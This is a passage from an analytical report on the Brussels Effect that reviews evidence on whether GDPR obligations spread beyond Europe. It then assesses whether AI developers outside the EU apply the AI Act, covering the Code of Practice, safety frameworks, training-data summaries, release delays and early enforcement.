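The first four conditions explain why an American company obeys EU law in Paris. Only the fifth explains why it would then treat people in Ohio the same way. Suppose the company has already paid to bring its European service into line. It has to bear that cost whatever it does next, so the cost doesn't affect the choice. The company can now give everyone the European version, or keep a looser one for the rest of the world. A single global version is cheaper if

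N × c < S

Here N is the number of customers outside the EU, c is the extra cost of treating one of them like an EU customer (such as lost advertising revenue or staff time), and S is the cost of maintaining a second version. For example, if c is €0.10 and S is €300,000, a company with a million customers outside the EU would pay €100,000 to treat them all this way, so it should run one version. A company with 50 million would pay €5 million, so it should run two.

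If costs drive the Brussels Effect, small companies and those with mostly European customers should be the most likely to apply the GDPR worldwide. But a company might also do so to please customers or avoid pressure from regulators at home. If these benefits are worth v per customer, the condition becomes N × (c − v) < S. This is true for any company whose v is larger than c, even if a second version would cost almost nothing.

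Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, argues that writers on the Brussels Effect should separate two motives they often lump together: companies may apply EU rules abroad to save costs or to attract customers. If the motive is cost, the EU in practice sets the rules for Americans whether they want them or not. Repressive governments could export their rules in the same way, Frankenreiter notes in a summary for ProMarket. If the motive is attracting customers, companies can later choose to drop the rules.

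### What companies promised

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies to meet the GDPR and applied them to users everywhere, including in the United States. Many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels Effect. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same, using weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the US and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 served Germany or Britain.

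American privacy policies changed when the GDPR took effect, but much less than European ones. Between April and July 2018, the average US policy grew by 17% and the average European one by 60%. More than a third of the US sites added no new text, and fewer than a fifth changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook did.

Longer policies do not necessarily give Americans more rights, so Frankenreiter also had a random sample of policies read by hand and scored on nine things the GDPR requires them to contain, such as a right to have data deleted and a legal reason for collecting it. In October 2018, the average site in the European sample met 6.1 of the nine requirements. The average among the 150 American sites was 3.0 for visitors from the EU and 1.2 for Americans. Ten of the 150 met more than half of the requirements for American users, and 52 did so for Europeans.

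Companies separated European users from everyone else in several ways. Amazon rewrote the privacy policies on its British and German sites but not its American one. WhatsApp did much the same, even though it belonged to Facebook. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but offered rights such as access and deletion only to users in Europe. In April 2018 Airbnb let anyone ask it to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 it allowed full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

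Frankenreiter then examined which of the 70 US sites that had strengthened their privacy policies for at least some users had treated Americans and Europeans alike. Contrary to the cost theory, larger sites were more likely to do so. A typical online shop with 22 million visits a month had a predicted 24% chance of a uniform policy, compared with 40% for one with 113 million. The share of visitors from the EU made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were by far the most likely to have a uniform policy, with a predicted chance of about 81% at 22 million visits a month. Keeping a second version costs them no more than it costs other sites, but their customers have more reason to care about privacy.

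These results suggest that reputation mattered more than cost, though the sample was only 70 sites, all among the most visited in the country. The largest companies may also have wanted to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary. Facebook announced its global policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data.

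Based on this evidence, Frankenreiter calls Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm". That is right as a count of websites, but less so as a measure of how many people are affected, because four of the five biggest online services adopted global policies and Americans spend a lot of their time on those services. The American groups that supported the GDPR could reasonably count this as a partial success.

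Even the global policies offered less than they seemed to. Facebook said it would use face recognition only for people who had turned it on. Europeans did have to opt in, but for many Americans it was on by default, which became part of the US government's case that Facebook settled for $5 billion. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Some commentators thought it did this to keep them beyond the reach of European regulators.

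*Contracting for Personal Data* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2019) compared privacy policies from several industries between 2014 and 2018 and found that the terms covered by the GDPR had become more protective. According to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, many firms had revised the policies they showed to Americans in ways that seemed to imply compliance, such as telling users about security breaches or letting them request copies of their data. These findings seem at first to contradict Frankenreiter, but Mahieu and colleagues point out that the study doesn't separate American firms from European ones, or policies for Americans from policies for Europeans. A policy that adds a paragraph on Europeans' rights would look more protective even if nothing had changed for Americans.

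The two studies' main findings differ, but Davis and Marotta-Wurgler also found low compliance overall and large differences between industries, which suggests that customer demand is a cause.

*Incomplete Contracts and Future Data Usage* (Frankenreiter, Gillis and Svirsky, 2023) has a comparison group, which the two earlier papers lack. It compares US websites that had some exposure to the EU with those that had none. Sites with exposure were more likely to drop from their American policies any mention of how the company could change the policy, while sites without exposure moved the other way. This is better evidence that EU law caused a change in the United States, but it isn't obvious that the change helped Americans.

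### What happened when people asked for their data

A privacy policy shows what a company says it will do. Mahieu and colleagues tested what companies did when someone asked for a copy of their personal data. They chose Canada because its federal privacy law had long included a right of access and had no relevant changes in 2018, so a change in Canadian law couldn't explain any improvement in companies' responses there.

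Nine people in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests to airlines and social media companies in April and May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect. Most of the correspondence continued after that date. The researchers rated each response as helpful or obstructive, or recorded that there was none. Excluding four requests that participants abandoned, Canadians got a helpful response to 14 of 44 requests (32%) and Europeans to 13 of 32 (41%). Twenty companies received requests from both places, and 12 of them sent the same or a very similar reply to both. The other eight were evenly split between those that gave Europeans the better answer and those that gave Canadians the better answer.

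The researchers then compared these results with two studies from 2013, using a statistical model that accounted for the company's industry, its headquarters location and the requester's persistence. They estimated a 91% probability that responses had improved for requests covered by EU law, and an 82% probability for requests that were not covered. They also estimated that the odds of a helpful reply to requests not covered by EU law had more than doubled.

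This is weaker evidence than the 82% suggests. The figure for Canada in 2013 rests on 11 requests, all to social media companies, and only one got a helpful answer. One more would have doubled the starting rate from 9% to 18%. Answers may also have improved everywhere for another reason, such as the download tools that social media companies had introduced. Mahieu and colleagues reply that responses improved by nearly the same amount whether or not EU law applied, so if a general trend explained the improvement, the GDPR would have had no effect even in Europe. That would be surprising, but a general trend would also produce similar improvements everywhere.

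Canadians already had a general right to request their data, but companies ignored it when Canada's privacy commissioner could not fine them. They seem to have complied better once the EU could fine them. Mahieu and colleagues conclude that expected enforcement was the main cause of the improvement, since the right itself had hardly changed. Americans had no comparable right, so the same improvement in procedures would have been less useful to them.

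### What websites did

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains that each one contacted. A typical web page contacts outside companies as it loads, for example to fetch advertisements or measure traffic, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. The researchers sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were, which together determine whether the GDPR applies.

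| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows the de facto Brussels Effect, which is clearly different from zero but small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% is a third of one domain. By the end of the study, the number of domains they contacted had risen well above its level before the GDPR. Contacts that set cookies had returned to their earlier level by October 2018, then fell on all four kinds of site at about the time two browsers began blocking tracking cookies.

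Caution may explain some of the fall. In 2018 it was unclear when a foreign site counted as targeting Europeans, and an American site with a few European readers might have removed a tracker in case the law applied. The study has no group of websites that the GDPR couldn't have affected, so Peukert and colleagues make only a limited causal claim, based on how closely the fall coincided with the law. They also found a side effect that spread beyond the EU, as Google lost fewer contacts than its rivals and so gained market share.

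### Why the results differ

The three kinds of study measured different things, and each costs a company a different amount to extend to people outside the EU. Mahieu and colleagues distinguish between a company's policy, its procedures and its practice.

Once lawyers have described how a company uses data, showing everyone that description costs less than writing a second version. Most of the companies studied showed Canadians and Europeans the same policy. Promising a right in that policy is different because the company has to honour it. WeChat, for instance, had one policy with a section on rights that applied only to EU residents. Frankenreiter scored policies mainly on rights, which helps explain why Americans did so badly.

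Setting up a system to handle requests is expensive, but each additional request costs little if the company automates the process. Mahieu and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the fixed cost for a large company at $91,000 a year. Once the system is in place, answering requests from Canadians as well adds little to that cost.

A company that changes how it uses data can lose revenue on every customer the change covers. According to Mahieu and colleagues, The New York Times stopped advertising to its European readers based on their behaviour but made no such change elsewhere. The researchers found no sign in the replies they collected that companies had changed how they used data, though most replies were too vague to be sure.

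The studies also sampled different companies. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the fall in outside contacts, whereas Frankenreiter found that the biggest sites were the most likely to give Americans equal rights. Both could be right, because a small site may remove a tracker for everybody when a second version isn't worth building, while a very large company may extend rights to everyone for the sake of its reputation. Companies in between, which have the means to separate their customers and less publicity to worry about, would then keep two versions. Neither study can test this, because Frankenreiter's sample contains no small sites and Peukert and colleagues don't measure rights.

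### Counting countries

The GDPR's spread to governments looks much stronger than its spread to companies. By Greenleaf's count, 172 countries had a data privacy law by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted one over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Totals vary with the definition of a privacy law. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 144 countries for the IAPP, a professional association (*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

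We can't tell from the count how many of these countries acted because of the EU. If countries would have kept passing laws at the long-run average of 3.3 a year without the GDPR, it could account for at most 2.1 more a year since 2020, or about ten by 2025. But that average includes the slow early decades, when few people outside large organisations used computers, so the rate might have risen without the GDPR. Using the average as a baseline may also understate the EU's role, because some of the earlier laws followed its 1995 directive.

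A simple count of countries with data privacy laws also gives a close copy of the GDPR the same weight as a short statute with no regulator to enforce it, and it misses changes to existing laws. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) counted 12 more countries with such laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded that revisions of older laws now matter more than new ones.

### Why governments copied

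The strongest case for European pressure involves adequacy decisions. Since 1995, EU law has restricted the transfer of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. If the Commission decides that a country's protection is adequate, companies can send data there without further safeguards. Governments therefore have a concrete incentive to pass laws like the EU's. Mahieu and colleagues cite research showing that adequacy was a key concern when Canada drafted its privacy law of 2000. The Commission recognised the law as adequate in December 2001.

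Bradford describes a different route, in which companies that already follow EU rules lobby their own governments to adopt them so that local competitors bear the same costs. The legal scholar Paul Schwartz, whose work Mahieu and colleagues summarise, argues that the EU's negotiations with other countries and the appeal of its model to many of their lawmakers mattered more than this lobbying or simple coercion. He also thinks companies changed because the laws changed, whereas in Bradford's account the companies changed first.

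Adequacy can't explain most of the 172 laws, because the Commission has granted adequacy decisions to only a small minority of countries, though others may have hoped for one. It also didn't lead the United States, the country that mattered most to the American groups, to pass a general privacy law. Washington had enough bargaining power to get the benefit of adequacy without such a law, by negotiating special arrangements that started with Safe Harbor.

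Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, compares Japan and Singapore, two rich Asian countries with close ties to the EU. She searches three decades of their laws for elements that first appeared in European rules, such as a duty to report data breaches within 72 hours. She then asks which of five mechanisms led the countries to adopt those elements. The EU drives two of them, incentives and what she calls socialisation, meaning regular contact through diplomacy and international organisations. The adopting country drives the other three: competition with rivals, learning from models that seem to work, and copying with little adaptation.

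European influence in Japan grew over time, mainly through socialisation. In Singapore it remained weak and came mainly through competition, which in Zhang's scheme includes bringing the law closer to other countries' to attract business. Two countries with similar links to the EU can therefore respond very differently. Zhang counts investment, aid, trade restrictions and fines as signs of an incentive, and bilateral talks as socialisation. The label for Japan is less certain because talks with the EU about adequacy seem to be both.

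Zhang also describes Corning's study of privacy reforms in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Corning argues that the Brussels Effect leaves out local conditions. These societies were going digital quickly and their governments needed privacy rules for domestic reasons, so the GDPR was a convenient template. On this account, the EU influenced the content of these laws more than the decision to pass them. Another study Zhang cites found a similar pattern in China, which adopted much of the GDPR's consumer protection but rejected the idea of privacy as a fundamental right.

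Countries that want to join the EU have another reason to pass laws like the GDPR, because they have to adopt EU law. Albania's law of December 2024 states that it aligns with the GDPR, according to a map of such laws by CEPA, a Washington think tank. Albania is a candidate for membership, so its law shouldn't count as evidence for a market-driven Brussels Effect. CEPA says other countries generally follow the GDPR because many share Europe's concerns and they want data to keep flowing.

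ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" for many countries and argues that such rules raise costs and hold back local firms. ITIF is a Washington think tank that usually favours lighter regulation of technology. The charge of imperialism is plausible where a government passed a law to keep access to European data, but much weaker where it used EU rules as a template for a law it already wanted. Compliance costs could be a problem in either case.

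Researchers have studied the effects of these copied laws much less than their spread. Switzerland aligned its privacy law with the GDPR in 2023, and *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that there is little empirical evidence on the effects of such legal transplants. Keck and Sikkink's distinction between changing policy and changing behaviour applies here too, and most of the evidence on countries concerns policy.

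### California's privacy law

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect. Like the GDPR, it lets people see and delete the data companies hold on them. Gunst and De Ville (2021), in *The Brussels Effect*, used process tracing to test whether the GDPR caused California's law. Their subtitle, "How the GDPR Conquered Silicon Valley", implies that the EU deserves much of the credit.

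The timing is consistent with GDPR influence, because the EU had adopted the regulation two years earlier. But this is only a hoop test, which a claim of influence must pass but which can't prove it. The stronger tests depend on the causal route being considered.

California's privacy law fits Bradford's explanation poorly, since under it companies already bound by the GDPR would have asked the state for similar rules. The law began as a ballot initiative, a proposal that goes directly to voters if enough of them sign a petition. While the state was still checking the signatures, AdExchanger's *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe* reported that many big companies were fighting the initiative. The GDPR could still have softened their resistance, since they had just built systems for answering Europeans' requests about their personal data.

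There is some evidence that California imitated the GDPR. AdExchanger described the state's privacy proposal as inspired by the GDPR, and said that the EU law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had together made data collection daily news. But the scandal alone might have drawn enough attention, and the two laws work differently. The GDPR forbids companies to use personal data without a legal basis, while California's law lets them collect it and gives people a right to stop its sale. Later privacy bills in other American states followed California's law more closely than the GDPR.

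Local advocates had a great deal of influence in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, led Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign behind the initiative. It collected about 625,000 signatures when it needed 366,000 valid ones. Legislators then passed their own law in exchange for the withdrawal of the initiative. If they had refused, voters could have passed the stricter version themselves, a threat that no American group can make in Brussels. The GDPR gave the campaigners a well-known example and probably made their demands seem less radical.

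California's experience therefore gives some support to the hope that American lawmakers would learn from the EU, but it does not support the idea that lobbying in Brussels was necessary for this to happen. American groups had also changed little in the GDPR. Frankenreiter draws a similar lesson from the evidence on companies and expects any broad change in American privacy practices to come from domestic economic and political forces.

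### What this predicts for the AI Act

Judging by the GDPR record, how far companies extend a duty outside the EU seems to depend on what the duty attaches to. A developer that trains one model and sells it worldwide can't easily make a separate one for Europe, so a safety test it runs for the AI Office also gives it information about the product Americans use. In the cost comparison, c is close to zero and S is very large. Duties that attach to a customer or a use are more like the right to deletion. A company can give human oversight and an explanation to a job applicant in Spain and neither to one in Ohio, just as Pinterest did with data rights. The duties on general-purpose models should therefore spread further than those on high-risk systems.

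Developers can more easily limit who sees the results. A developer could give its documentation to the AI Office alone, and Americans would benefit only if the developer then fixed the problems it found.

If Mahieu and colleagues are right that expected enforcement changes conduct, the AI Act's effects abroad should also depend on when enforcement begins. The Commission has been able to fine model developers for only a few months. Most high-risk duties haven't begun, so those rules probably haven't had much global effect yet. Early results could also overstate the lasting effect, since the fall in web tracking outside the GDPR's scope disappeared within months and Airbnb withdrew a right it had just granted.

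The comparison with the GDPR is weakest for governments, because the AI Act has no adequacy mechanism, the incentive that worked on Canada. A country that copies the Act gets no easier access to the EU market for its developers, who must still meet the EU's own requirements. The nearest equivalent is an agreement that lets a country's testing bodies certify products for sale in the EU, and a government can sign one without copying the Act. Imitation, competition for business, domestic demand and the wish to join the EU can still spread the Act's rules, but they produced looser copies of the GDPR, or in Singapore's case very little.

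Zhang stresses that European data rules were influencing other countries long before the GDPR, through a 1981 Council of Europe convention and the EU's 1995 directive. Governments that copied the GDPR were often updating laws already modelled on European rules. The AI Act has no such predecessor, so a government adopting similar rules has to start from nothing or from its existing laws on products, privacy and discrimination.

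The AI Act is also an unsettled model. The Digital Omnibus changed it within two years. The Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR too, but only after nearly ten years, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. A government that had copied the AI Act's original deadlines in 2025 would now be imposing duties on its own companies that European companies do not yet face.

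## Do AI developers outside the EU follow the AI Act beyond the EU market?

American developers follow parts of the AI Act for models they sell worldwide, but mostly the parts that match what they were already doing, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and publishing safety policies. The largest developers were late, even in Europe, to meet new requirements they disliked, such as providing a summary of the data used to train a model. The evidence is still preliminary because enforcement has barely begun.

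### The forecast of 2022

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the most detailed forecast, based on the Commission's draft of the Act. It divides a company's response into two decisions: whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rules and, if so, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too. The Act can affect products abroad only if it is stricter than other countries' rules on some point, since otherwise companies have nothing to change there.

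They expected the answer to differ by product. Among high-risk systems, which the Commission thought would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, they considered a worldwide effect most likely for medical devices, software that manages workers, some legal software and some biometric systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets tend to be regional. It also differed by duty:

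| Part of the Act | Forecast in 2022 | Can events test it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, record-keeping, robustness and security in high-risk systems | Likely to spread for some products | No, the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose models | May spread | Partly, since the duties began in August 2025 |
| Chatbot notices and labels on AI-made content | Modest chance | Barely, since most of these duties began in August 2026 |
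| Bans | Small chance, by changing what people find acceptable | In principle, since February 2025 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, so the prediction that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about cannot yet be tested. That leaves mainly their tentative remark about foundation models. The Commission's draft had no rules for these models, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add some.

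Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast is also hard to prove wrong. They expected multinational companies to offer "some EU-compliant AI products" outside the EU, and a single maker of medical scanners could make that true. Two months earlier, Alex Engler had published a more sceptical forecast for Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect*. Engler defined the Brussels effect more narrowly, as the EU setting worldwide standards on its own through the appeal of its 450 million consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung counted any spread of EU rules, whether or not market forces caused it, so both forecasts could be right.

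### Duties that stay with the model

Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea for general-purpose models is "early forking". Some rules require a company to change a basic feature early in development. To also offer a version without that change, the company has to split the product at that point and maintain both versions from then on. Other rules affect only the finished product, so the company can make the required changes for one country at the last moment.

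A developer trains a model, adjusts its behaviour, and then puts it into a product with filters, notices and settings. Suppose a developer spends €200 million on training and €4 million on the safety tests the Act requires. The test results apply to every customer because they all use the same model. To sell Americans an untested model, the developer would have to train a second one for another €200 million, and it would still have to test the first. However, it could show or hide a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, depending on their location, for the cost of a few days' programming.

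Security measures, like tests, carry over outside the EU. A model stolen from a server in California is the same one Europeans use, so a developer can't protect only the European copy. Copyright rules may carry over as well. EU law lets owners reserve their works from data mining, and the Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those reservations. If a developer removes the reserved works before training, the model it offers in the US is trained without them too.

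Safeguards are less certain to spread beyond the EU. If the tests show that a model gives useful help with making a weapon, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests or put a filter between the model and its users. The developer could easily switch off a filter outside the EU, but would have little reason to, because a weapon made with the unfiltered version could be used anywhere and the company would face the scandal.

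*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a 2025 paper by Crum, argues that the Act is procedural and open-ended, and that its influence abroad looks more like regulators learning from one another than like the Brussels Effect. The Code of Practice fits that description because it leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. So even if every developer followed it worldwide, the EU would have spread a procedure for assessing risk but not any particular level of safety.

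### Companies that cite the Act

The figure that journalists quote most often as evidence of a Brussels Effect for AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported for Euronews that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. That is 47% of a small group. The Foundation examined 2,973 companies, of which 13% said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the Act. The number of companies outside the EU that cite it is therefore

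2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or about 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of the 96, which is about 34 companies, and roughly 18 of those are in information technology.

The 47% also sounds higher than it is, because most of the sample is outside the EU. The full study, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), counts 676 companies in Europe excluding Britain, and some of those are Swiss or Norwegian. At least 77% of the sample is therefore outside the EU, and if location made no difference, about 77% of the companies citing the Act would be too, rather than 47%. By these figures, at least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, against at most 4% of the others. This roughly fourfold difference is what one would expect of a law that mainly affects people who do business in Europe.

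The Foundation used a language model to read companies' annual reports, policies and websites, and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. This is a reasonable way to count what companies publish, but it can miss companies that follow the Act without mentioning it and count companies that mention it but have changed nothing. Practices were rarer than policies. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring human oversight of their AI systems, and 2.7% reported keeping a formal register of their AI models. Hajdari notes that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

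Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data. This probably has more to do with their size and industry than with the Act. The Foundation found that the largest companies were much more likely to have such arrangements, and nearly 40% of the non-EU companies citing the Act are in information technology.

Hajdari first writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later acknowledges that the Act applies extraterritorially, as does the Foundation's study. The data don't show which of the 96 companies sell AI in Europe, so it is unclear how many are preparing for a legal duty and how many have adopted the Act voluntarily.

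Companies cited the Act more than four times as often as the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST (53% against 12%), which suggests that they take more notice of a binding law. This is striking for firms in a country with no general federal AI law. But 43.6% of the companies with a framework cited something other than the standard ones, often alongside nothing else, so the Act is far from a shared standard.

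The Foundation's next edition could help show why companies cite the Act outside the EU. The companies wrote these disclosures when they expected the high-risk rules to start in August 2026. If citations outside the EU fall now that the rules have moved to December 2027, the companies were preparing for the deadline. If citations hold steady, some companies probably find the Act useful regardless of the deadline. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times about the same data, argues that companies will find it too complex and risky to run separate systems of AI governance. It also says that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

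### Who signed the Code of Practice

Signing the Code is a public commitment, so it is better evidence than a mention in an annual report. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups whose governments had tried to keep foundation models out of the Act. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

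Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and asks for work that the leading ones already did to some extent, while the two chapters xAI left out cover information companies prefer to keep private and material they would rather not pay for.

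Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice, none of which concerned customers outside Europe. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

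Meta's refusal to sign the Code counts against the view that companies with the most to lose in Europe are the most likely to commit. Meta has a vast number of European users, while several companies with a much smaller presence there signed. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has since met at least one of the duties that the Code covers.

### Safety frameworks and what came first

The Code's safety chapter asks a developer to write a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading American developers apply such frameworks to their models wherever they sell them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three came out before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the Code, so their use outside the EU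 is not clear evidence of the Brussels Effect that Siegmann and Anderljung thought possible. The Code's drafters partly wrote down what these companies were already doing, so some of the influence ran from California to Brussels. California has also passed its own law requiring large developers to publish their safety measures, which gives them a second legal reason to keep the frameworks.

A stronger test is whether developers changed their frameworks where the Code's requirements differed from them. Harmful manipulation is the best case to examine because it is one of the Code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, and did not limit the addition to Europe. This timing is consistent with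 an EU effect at Google but doesn't prove one, since Google DeepMind had its own research on manipulation and might have added the risk anyway. An internal document giving the Code as the reason would settle the question.

### The summary of training data

Developers have to base their public summary of training data on a template from the AI Office. They can't easily restrict the summary to Europe, because American authors can also read a public website. How much Americans benefit from this requirement therefore depends partly on whether developers comply.

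At first, the biggest AI developers outside the EU did not follow the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of older models have until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed a more demanding template for the summary, pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three signatories of the Code of Practice had released new models without the summary they had promised. Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in early 2026.

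By July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers to fine began, the blogger Kieran Maynard had found summaries of training data from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine influenced these companies more than the duty to publish did, as Mahieu and colleagues concluded about the GDPR. A California law that has required developers to publish information about training data since January 2026 may also explain the summaries. But some of these companies used the AI Office's form, which they are unlikely to have done just to comply with California law. This is the best evidence so far that the Act has given people outside Europe something they would not otherwise have had.

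Maynard found that each company published its summary in its own format and wherever it liked, that nobody keeps a list of the summaries, and that nobody checks whether the answers in them are true. In August 2026 the European Commission was still writing to developers that had published nothing.

### Products that Europeans get late

Some companies respond to EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe or changing it there, but companies have mostly stayed in the EU market, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report, covers 375 language models and related releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

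The researchers then looked for the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data, and nine to other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its duties for models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and enforcement had not begun.

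Britain's data protection law is much like the EU's, but model releases were delayed more often in the EU. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, how regulators use a law matters more to companies than its text. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached the EU late.

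The best-known cases point to several laws. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* blames the AI rules in its title, but its examples mostly predate them:

- Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, four months before the Act's duties for models began. Its chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the US.
- Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, arrived nine months late, and at first in only eight EU countries.
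- Apple held back its AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

Siegmann and Anderljung warned that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act might affect how big companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also expected most of the two laws' effects to stay in Europe, because making separate versions of products would be cheap. Apple's delay supports both points.

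CEPA described uncertainty over whether the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools affected voice models that can detect feelings from speech, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. If the ban delayed such a feature, it did so only in Europe, so this is not an example of the bans changing products elsewhere, which Siegmann and Anderljung called a small chance.

Companies that want looser rules also have an interest in blaming the law. Euronews (2026) found that they most often cite the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection rules as their reasons. Bill Echikson, a think-tank fellow quoted in Fortune (2025), attributed most of the delays to uncertainty about fines but thought it possible that companies were "making a political point about overregulation". GovAI's researchers relied on public sources, including companies' own statements, so their count of 56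 may be somewhat too high.

When a company withholds or alters a product for Europe, it shows that it can identify its European customers and is willing to treat them differently, which makes it less likely to follow a similar duty worldwide. In 2026 the US government was the greater obstacle to Europeans' access to AI products. According to the GovAI report, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos that it offered to selected organisations.

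### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission could not investigate developers, order them to correct anything or fine them during the first year of the model duties, which ended on 2 August 2026. It can now do all three, and can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Until August the AI Office had been very cooperative. In its requests, it assumed that developers had used that time to write their documentation, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the Code or find another way to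 meet its three chapters. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. A company that ignores a first request gets a second one and can then be fined for not answering.

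Most of these questions concern duties that a developer can't confine to Europe. If an American company tightened its security or gave outside evaluators more access in response, its customers everywhere would benefit. The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any have done so.

The Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, about one for each company that received questions about copyright alone. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The channels should help, because a regulator this small depends on outsiders to tell it where to look.

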